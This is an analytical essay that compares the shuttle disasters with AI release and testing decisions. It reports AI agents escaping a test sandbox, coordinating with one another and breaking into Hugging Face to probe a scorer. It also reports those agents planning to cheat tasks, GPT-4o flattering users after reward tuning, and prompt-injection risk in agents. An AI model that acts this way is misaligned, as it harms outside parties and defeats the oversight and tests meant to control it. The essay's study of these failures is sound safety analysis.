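# Limits of the Challenger and Columbia analogy for AI release decisions

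## The two shuttle decisions and how they are applied to AI

NASA lost two space shuttles and all seven astronauts aboard each. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth. In both cases, the fault that caused the accident had appeared on earlier flights, and NASA's engineers and managers had decided that they could keep flying with it.

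Writers on artificial intelligence often cite the two accidents as a warning to companies that build advanced AI models. They compare the decision to launch a shuttle with a company's decision to release an AI model, or a changed version of one, to users. In both cases, people must judge, often in a hurry, whether a system they only partly understand is safe enough to use. Whether the comparison holds depends on what went wrong at NASA, which two official inquiries described in detail.

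### Challenger: the seals and the teleconference

Each shuttle lifted off with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster consisted of steel segments stacked end to end. At every joint, two rubber O-rings were meant to keep the burning gas inside, the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission after its chairman, found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch these rings. A test in 1977 showed that pressure bent the joint open, although the designers had expected it to close, and an engineer at Marshall asked for a redesign. Thiokol doubted that the problem was serious, and the basic design stayed. In December 1982 Marshall formally stopped counting the second ring as a dependable backup, which placed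 the joint among the parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its rule that the shuttle must be able to survive such a failure.

Hot gas first eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. After a February 1984 flight damaged two rings, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA's senior managers approved the next flight on that reasoning. Erosion had become an acceptable risk, a known hazard that an organisation has formally decided to tolerate. Then, on a flight in April 1985, one ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the gas damaged the ring behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six consecutive flights. In July, Roger Boisjoly,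 a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned his vice-president in writing that the same failure in another type of joint could be fatal.

None of this stopped a launch at the flight readiness review, NASA's formal sequence of meetings in which contractors and managers certified a shuttle as fit to launch. The review had four levels. Contractors certified their own components in writing, project managers at the NASA centres endorsed those certifications, the programme manager in Houston did the same for the shuttle as a whole, and a conference under a headquarters official gave final approval about two weeks before launch. Managers at higher levels received less detail. In February 1985, after hot gas had blackened the grease between two O-rings on a cold-weather flight, managers at a middle level considered an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern. Those at the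 top level saw a single chart with no mention of temperature. No one mentioned the O-rings at Challenger's own review on 15 January 1986.

On the afternoon of 27 January, after crosswinds had delayed the launch by a day, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference on whether to launch. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Boisjoly explained that cold, hard rubber would seal more slowly. He could not quantify the danger when asked, and another participant remarked that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

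Marshall's managers attacked the recommendation. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might delay the launch until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that it was having no effect. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line, called the evidence inconclusive and recommended launch. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

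Lund later explained the reversal to the Rogers Commission. He said Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening its engineers were trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard the argument, because Mulloy considered it closed and a matter for his own level. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about it. The joint temperature the next morning was 31°F. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overridden their engineers, at Marshall's urging, to satisfy an important customer.

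### Columbia: the foam and the missing pictures

Columbia's fault was in the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, design engineers were extremely worried early in the programme that loose foam would damage the orbiter's fragile heat shield. The shuttle's specifications did not allow for such debris, but foam may have come off on every mission, according to the Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

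NASA reclassified the foam problem in small steps. It had planned from the start to replace damaged heat-shield tiles between flights and had budgeted for it, so foam damage came to look like routine maintenance. Engineers labelled new strikes "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002, on another shuttle flight, a large piece of foam broke off the bipod ramp, a section of the tank that had shed foam before, and damaged part of a booster. Managers had classed earlier losses from that spot as in-flight anomalies, but they put this one in a lower category and later postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's mission.

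Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later foam from the same section struck its left wing. NASA (2011) reported in a case study that nobody noticed until a routine review of launch photographs the next day. Engineers at several centres began work without waiting for orders, and some asked the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled the first request, from the Kennedy Space Center, and apologised to the Defense Department because the engineers had bypassed the proper channels. They then told the team analysing the strike to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures, without explaining how, although only the pictures could have shown whether the need existed. The New York Times (2003) reported that a senior headquarters official had also declined an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency, and that Linda Ham, who chaired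 the mission's management team, said she had never learned of the requests.

The engineers had no pictures, only a computer model called Crater, which Boeing's analysts applied to an impact 400 times outside the model's validated limits. The team described its results as uncertain, but a manager left out this uncertainty when condensing the presentation into a short oral briefing for Ham's group. In *NASA Team Dismissed Foam Strike*, a CBS News analysis of the meeting transcripts, Harwood found long exchanges about a minor temperature problem in a research module and surprisingly little about the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified the physical cause of the loss as a breach that the foam had opened in the leading edge of the wing. Furniss, reporting the Board chairman's testimony to Congress, noted that it is unknown whether pictures would have saved the crew.

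Challenger's managers made their decision before launch, in a single evening. Columbia was already in orbit, and its managers had about two weeks to find out how serious a warning was. They were more like a company monitoring a model already in use than one deciding whether to release it.

### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Engineers analyse an unexpected fault, conclude that the system tolerated it, and fly again. This sets a precedent, so they treat the next occurrence as expected and need to extend their argument only slightly to accept a slightly worse one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's growing stock of tolerated damage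 to an elastic waistband.

In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that she had expected to find the "amoral, calculating managers" of the Rogers Commission's report, who threw caution aside. In the National Archives she found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure, and that the Commission had misunderstood the language NASA managers used. Engineers could examine the O-rings only after a flight. They worked out what had gone wrong and repaired it, and the shuttle kept returning safely.

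Vaughan's reading conflicts with a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, who called the launches a kind of Russian roulette in which NASA lowered its standards each time it got away with a risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose inquiry Vaughan joined, replied that a person playing Russian roulette knows death may be imminent. NASA's managers did not believe they were taking that kind of risk. They judged one launch at a time, and uneventful flights between those with problems made each warning look weak. They also halted launches over faults they recognised as dangerous, such as defective wiring, which suggests they were not indifferent to the crew.

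Vaughan's account fits Columbia better than it fits the last months before Challenger. The Board found no documents showing rising alarm about foam. At Thiokol, Boisjoly had put his fear of a fatal accident in writing, and his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" Vaughan's account explains why they failed to persuade managers who sincerely trusted a conclusion that years of formal reviews had endorsed. It also changes the remedy, because NASA had reached disaster largely through its own safety procedures rather than through managers who knowingly gambled and could be replaced. The Board warned that new personnel alone would not fix the problem.

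### The analogy in writing about AI

In *Organizational Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) argue from Challenger that disaster can strike an expert and well-meaning organisation even when competitive pressure is low, since the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by 1986. They add that people understand AI far less well than rocketry. NASA had no rival about to overtake it, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes an agency under pressure from tight budgets and launch schedules before both accidents. The Board traces part of the later strain to the end of the Cold War, which removed the main political support for human spaceflight. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that keeping up the pace of launches had taken priority over safety. Challenger is therefore evidence that disaster can strike an organisation without a close competitor, but it is poor evidence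 about organisations under little pressure of any kind.

Johann Rehberger and Simon Willison apply the idea more narrowly, to the security of AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, and the agent may carry them out. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's argument that companies let agents do more, with less human checking, because earlier runs went well, and so mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security. This closely resembles the O-ring case, since the flaw is known and people treat a run of uneventful uses as evidence that it is harmless.

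In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. He said he was among the people who give these agents almost unlimited control of their machines. He also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that none had happened. Those failed forecasts neither refute nor support him, because a long period without such an attack could occur whether people are normalizing a dangerous practice or the practice is safe enough.

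A 2026 forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, applies the comparison to Anthropic. The company had disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 helped to debug, under time pressure, the software used to test it. Anthropic named the risk in its own documents and still released the model, much as NASA had recorded O-ring erosion and still flown. The analogy is imperfect because Anthropic published its admission, whereas officials at the top-level review of Challenger were told nothing about the seals.

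Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic case in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019, and identify four mechanisms that they also see at AI companies.

Production pressure gives people a reason to cut back the delays that safety work causes, until those who urge caution have to prove the danger, as Thiokol's engineers did in 1986. Barkett and colleagues find this pressure in the competition among the leading AI companies and between the United States and China. Past success gives false assurance when people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA for relying on past success when it should have tested. The worry in AI is that each model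 that passes its tests and causes no visible catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for a more capable successor.

Structural secrecy means that the ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from the people who decide, without anyone intending to hide it. The 18-page analysis that was cut to one chart is an example from the shuttle program. For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues point to safety teams that work apart from product teams and leadership, and to researchers who resigned saying that their employers put products before safety. Eroded oversight occurs when inspectors grow too close to the people they inspect. Their main example is Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. NASA would have been an equally good example, because no safety representative took part in the Challenger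 teleconference, and those who attended Columbia's meetings only listened and concurred. Barkett and colleagues object that AI companies likewise define, conduct and enforce the tests meant to restrain them.

"Consistency is not proof," Barkett and colleagues write. Resignations and revised safety policies are consistent with an organisation that is drifting toward failure, but also with one that is learning under difficult conditions. All three of their cases also ended badly, so the cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often organisations with the same traits avoid an accident. They suggest distinguishing drift from learning by checking whether rules change in response to new safety evidence, which points to learning, or to competitors' moves, which points to normalization. They leave that comparison to future research.

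Barkett and colleagues also concede that NASA and AI companies differ. An engineer can remove an O-ring and measure its erosion, while the warning signs in an AI model are diffuse and often hard to tell from normal behaviour. AI developers also discuss the dangers of their work far more openly than NASA did. Barkett and colleagues think the poor visibility of AI faults makes matters worse, because people can't correct faults they can't see. A critic could answer that a company has nothing to normalise without a clear standard and a measurable departure from it.

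A difference between the shuttle decisions and an AI release matters only if the lesson depended on the feature that differs. Vaughan's lesson concerned how people reasoned about a fault, so it does not matter that AI models have no rubber seals. The lesson did depend on some other features of NASA's situation: engineers could see that the hardware was departing from its specification, managers could wait for warmer weather without losing their place to a rival, and a wrong decision caused deaths that no later correction could undo. Where an AI company's situation differs on one of these points, the lesson may apply less strongly, or more strongly because the danger is harder to notice or stop.

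## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: frequent updates and unclear warning signs

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Some people who tested the update before release had doubts, as some engineers did before the Challenger launch. But nobody at OpenAI had measured the flattery beforehand, and unlike a shuttle launch, the release could be reversed.

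### The decision to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the main source for what happened, and it is the company's own account. The Rogers Commission, by contrast, questioned people on both sides of the argument over whether to launch Challenger.

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated it.

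Part of that training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone, but the flattering answer wins by 15 to 13 if the two signals count equally. OpenAI believes something similar happened, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers and the update weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also suspects that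 other changes in the update contributed, including one to how ChatGPT uses its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions. A small group of users also tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mainly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said it "felt" slightly off, mostly in tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and none of the tests required for release measured it, although OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

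OpenAI chose the figures over the testers' impressions. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that launching had been the wrong decision.

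Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' judgment. The A/B test was a particularly poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. Successful flattery would improve the model's results in such a test.

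The testers' position was somewhat like that of Boisjoly, who could not quantify the danger he described on the eve of the Challenger launch. But Thiokol's engineers named the part that might fail, explained how and formally recommended a delay, while OpenAI's testers expressed a vague unease. In its account, OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how seriously the company should have taken their unease before the release.

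### The temperature record of the O-rings

NASA, by contrast, had physical evidence. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident compared the condition of the O-rings after earlier flights with their temperature at launch. It counted a flight as having O-ring damage if hot gas had eroded a ring, blown past it or overheated it.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
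|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, four flights picked at random from these 24 would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 tries. The pattern is still strong even though this figure slightly overstates it, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results.

The managers who discussed the launch on 27 January 1986 did not see the effect of cold because they compared only the damaged flights with one another. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had three damaged rings, a flight at 75°F had two, and the five flights in between had one each. On a graph these points form a rough U, which seemed to show that cold made no difference. *Challenger*, a university teaching note by Cherry, reprints part of a 1989 article by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley that explains the error. People had left the undamaged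 flights off the graph because they thought those flights contributed no information. All 17 of them had been warm, so including them would have revealed the effect of cold.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then used data from 23 of the earlier launches to estimate the danger. They fitted a logistic regression, which models how the probability of an event changes with another quantity, in this case temperature. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch. Postponing the launch until it was 60°F would have reduced their estimate to about 2 percent. The figure for 31°F is uncertain because the model extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight.

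Even with a 13 percent risk, a launch at 31°F would probably have succeeded. NASA could then have counted it as further evidence that the seals tolerated cold.

Thiokol also had some laboratory evidence. In early 1985, its engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint opens at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. The seal had to work within a fraction of a second, so even the result at 75°F was poor. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall in August 1985 but did not mention temperature in its presentation there on 10 September.

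### How clear the warnings were at the time

This record makes the danger look obvious, but much of it became clear only after the accident. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes the signals as mixed, because better flights followed damaged ones, and says they eventually became routine. Some were also weak, because they arose in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur.

The January 1985 flight at 53°F was a weak signal. The shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three nights of record cold, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) said the damage to its seals indicated that a joint had nearly failed. Engineers realised they needed better data on cold, but they judged such weather unlikely to return to Florida, and the work received low priority. On the eve of the Challenger launch, they still had no test data on how cold affected seal erosion. The 1985 laboratory tests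 had measured only how quickly the rubber sprang back.

The engineers had another explanation for the damage. Putty in the joints was supposed to keep hot gas away from the O-rings, but NASA's pressure test of the seals could blow holes in it. When NASA doubled the test pressure in one type of joint in 1983, the share of flights with O-ring problems there rose from 12 to 56 percent. After it doubled the pressure again in 1985, the share reached 88 percent. Because the pressure test plainly contributed to the damage, the effect of cold was harder to pick out.

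Engineers also learned about the seals' condition late, because they could examine them only after a flight. The flight on which a ring failed to seal at all took off on 29 April 1985. Thiokol did not discover the failure until it took the joint apart on 25 June, eight days after another shuttle had launched.

The shuttle's warning signs were therefore measurable but not clear to the people making the decisions. This removes part of the supposed contrast with AI. The remaining difference is that NASA had recorded the condition of the seals after each flight, so anyone could later plot the missing points and find the pattern. OpenAI had no comparable record of flattery. It could have tested each version of GPT-4o for flattery, but its release process did not require this.

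Barkett and colleagues argue that AI faults are more worrying because they are hard to see. The GPT-4o case supports this view, at least for the period before release. OpenAI had no measurement of flattery, so the testers' doubts were unlikely to outweigh favourable figures. After release, the fault was easier to detect than O-ring damage, and OpenAI recognised it within three days. The visibility argument is stronger for faults that users enjoy or do not notice, since those could persist for months.

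Because the problem was hard to see, it is also harder to say that OpenAI was normalizing deviance, as NASA did with erosion it had measured. OpenAI did have a standard, since its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI describes a missing test and a warning it discounted, rather than staff measuring a departure from that standard and gradually tolerating a larger one. The closer parallel is with Thiokol's managers, who treated inconclusive evidence of danger as a reason to launch.

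### Delayed harm and the lawsuits

Flattery is easy to recognise in a conversation, but its effect on a person may take weeks to appear, and a rating given right after an answer cannot record it. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's later account acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

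People have since sued OpenAI over harm of this kind. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a San Francisco case involving GPT-4o, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes the litigation as mounting and reports that a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco. They accuse OpenAI of negligence that led to the death of a 15-year-old and damaged other users' mental health.

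These are plaintiffs' allegations, not court findings. OpenAI's admission that it should not have launched the April update does not establish them, because it concerns the model's behaviour and not an injury to any particular person. OpenAI has contested liability in a different kind of case, brought over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack.

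Proving that the April update caused an injury would be especially difficult. The update was in general use for only a few days, but GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024 and remained there after the rollback. Someone who used ChatGPT for months may have spent little or no time with the withdrawn version. A suit over GPT-4o may therefore concern the model's design more generally, and a suit over ChatGPT may involve another model.

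Any plaintiff who blames a chatbot for self-harm also has difficulty proving causation, because saved conversations show what the chatbot wrote but not what the person would have done without it. People already in distress may turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy use before a suicide could be a cause of the distress, a result of it, or both.

The number of lawsuits does not measure how much harm ChatGPT causes. About 500 million people were using it each week in April 2025, and some of them would have harmed themselves without it. Looking only at the tragedies repeats the mistake of plotting only the damaged flights. Researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use the model, or who used different versions. Without such a comparison, OpenAI also could not infer from a lack of lawsuits that a model was safe.

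### Rollback and continuous deployment

Each shuttle launch was a separate event that NASA could not undo, whereas ChatGPT changes while people are using it, and OpenAI can replace the model behind it. This weakens the shuttle lesson about launching under uncertainty. When a company can quickly detect and reverse a fault, releasing a model under some uncertainty may be reasonable, because real use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI makes this argument for subtle faults such as changes in tone, but says it tests extensively for known severe risks before launch.

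A rollback does not undo what people did on the model's advice, and it happens only if someone notices the fault. After the April release, OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback, the same kind of evidence that had misled it before launch. OpenAI caught this change, which was conspicuous, but a milder shift towards flattery might have improved the ratings and stayed in place. The next update would then have started from a more flattering model.

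Frequent updates also make it easier for an important change to escape close review. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It publishes detailed safety reports for big launches, and it admitted that it had reviewed general behaviour less formally than established safety risks. Afterwards it concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch.

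Formal review of every release would not be enough by itself, as NASA's experience shows. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems, and Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem while it was still working on a solution. Staff entered it as closed in NASA's tracking system. Two NASA managers later said this was a mistake and the reason nobody raised the O-rings as an open problem in the reviews for Challenger. Reviewers can miss a known fault if it is no longer on their list, and OpenAI's list had never included sycophancy.

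Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, with enforceable criteria for rollback. They warn that stages offer little protection if a model advances unless someone proves it is unsafe, which was the burden Thiokol's engineers faced. Each step should require positive evidence of safety, and the people who can stop a release should be independent of those who want to ship it.

OpenAI's reforms address part of the problem. It promised to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is a tester's judgement. This policy would have given the doubts about the April update more weight. But OpenAI did not say that anyone independent of the launch decision could stop a release, or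 what results would trigger a rollback.

This argument assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. OpenAI could withdraw the April version because it ran on the company's own service. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make them stop using the old one. Publishing weights is therefore closer to a shuttle launch, and the case for settling doubts beforehand is stronger. Rollback also cannot remedy harm that a model causes during internal testing, before any release decision.

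## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: stopping work when rivals continue

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release review would have considered it. Afterwards OpenAI stopped some of its work while its competitors carried on. NASA was not in that position after either shuttle accident.

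### How the agents left the test

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn known flaws in real software into working attacks. OpenAI wanted to find the limit of its models' abilities, so it ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. It intended each agent to work alone on an isolated computer, whose only outside connection was a shared service for installing software.

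The agents found flaws in that service and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. The independent evaluator METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some declined and called the attack unethical in their written reasoning.

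Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Before the break-in, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they inferred from a published paper about the test that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI (2026) at first described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

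According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 logged events and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. It published its account on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert.

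### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the first message from one agent to others to 12 May, during training, and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July, heavy agent activity took the shared service offline. Security staff closed the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Agents set up a new board on 8 July, the day OpenAI announced internally that the rebuild was complete.

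This sequence closely resembles the shuttle cases. As at Challenger's top-level review, the people deciding whether to continue lacked information that another group had. OpenAI also repaired the damage without understanding its cause, much as NASA replaced tiles after each foam strike. But the evidence for this part comes from OpenAI alone. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and read transcripts of the agents' work, though their remit did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own response.

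### Harm before any release decision

A flight readiness review covers a shuttle that is about to fly. An equivalent review of AI models just before release would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because the harm occurred while OpenAI was measuring how dangerous its models were. An O-ring that fails in a laboratory endangers at most the people nearby, but an AI agent with network access can harm an outside company during a test.

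On 27 January 1967, a fire during a NASA launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. In *The Next Accident*, the space historian Chaikin writes that many people had believed pure oxygen in the cabin was safe because earlier spacecraft had used it without a fire. The shuttle lesson about false assurance therefore applies to testing too, but the review has to happen before the test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company rates dangerous capabilities and what safeguards each rating requires, already had a section on increasing safeguards before internal use.

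Testing a model without all its safeguards makes sense because a malicious user may find a way around them. This justified reducing the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, but OpenAI could still have monitored the agents. The company had systems that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the break-in.

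### How long each organisation stopped

NASA did not launch another shuttle for about 32 months after Challenger and almost two and a half years after Columbia. OpenAI's interruptions were much shorter. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then considered each type of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a larger training run stayed on hold until 28 August, 40 days after the security alert.

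Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company did so partly because of the break-in and partly because it had found signs that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the attack, might have reached the highest level of cyber danger in OpenAI's rules.

Comparing 32 months with two weeks makes OpenAI look more careless than it was, because each shuttle accident killed seven people and the break-in injured nobody. A closer parallel is the O-ring that failed to seal in April 1985, after which NASA kept waiving its own launch constraint. OpenAI did more after the break-in than NASA did after that failure, although its response to the 4 July outage had been much like NASA's.

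OpenAI's pause was also less complete than a shuttle grounding and harder to verify. A grounded shuttle carries no crew, and anyone can see that it is not flying. OpenAI kept selling its existing products and continued some smaller-scale training, and outsiders had no direct way to check what it had paused.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling this very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no security or safety incident prompted the delay.

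The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. It excludes the benefit of better security for the next model, which was the delay's main purpose.

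Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps doing it as AI takes over AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had already argued that the company should stop altogether.

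### Why one company hesitates to stop alone

Race pressure is a firm's incentive to continue because stopping would let a rival gain. Suppose two firms share a market worth 8 points. If both pause or both continue, each gets 4. If only one continues, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. Each firm that continues also adds a risk of a serious accident, which would damage trust in the whole industry. That added risk takes an average of 2 points from each firm.

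| | Firm B pauses | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
| Firm A continues | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B pauses, A earns 5 by continuing and 4 by pausing. If B continues, A earns 0 by continuing and loses 1 by pausing. A does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore continue and earn 0, although each would have earned 4 if both had paused.

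In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow everyone down together.

But if each firm that continues adds accident harm of 4 instead of 2, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A company that thought its next model dangerous enough would therefore stop out of self-interest alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. He rejects a general pause because he believes it can, and because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He would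 pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei and Lifland disagree about the danger as well as about what rivals would do.

If a pause is so short that the rival gains only 1 point of market share, pausing is again better in both columns of the table. Race pressure is therefore a better reason to refuse a pause of years than one of a few weeks.

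A company may also benefit from being careful. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that competitors became more interested in those practices when candidates told them this. In the example, an advantage worth more than 1 point would make pausing worthwhile. Amodei's evidence is his own recruiting experience, which does not show that the effect is strong enough to sustain a long pause.

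When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic did not immediately do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Yet Anthropic and Meta had both reported similar escapes during internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). By September, Amodei was urging every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

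### What the companies' rules say about rivals

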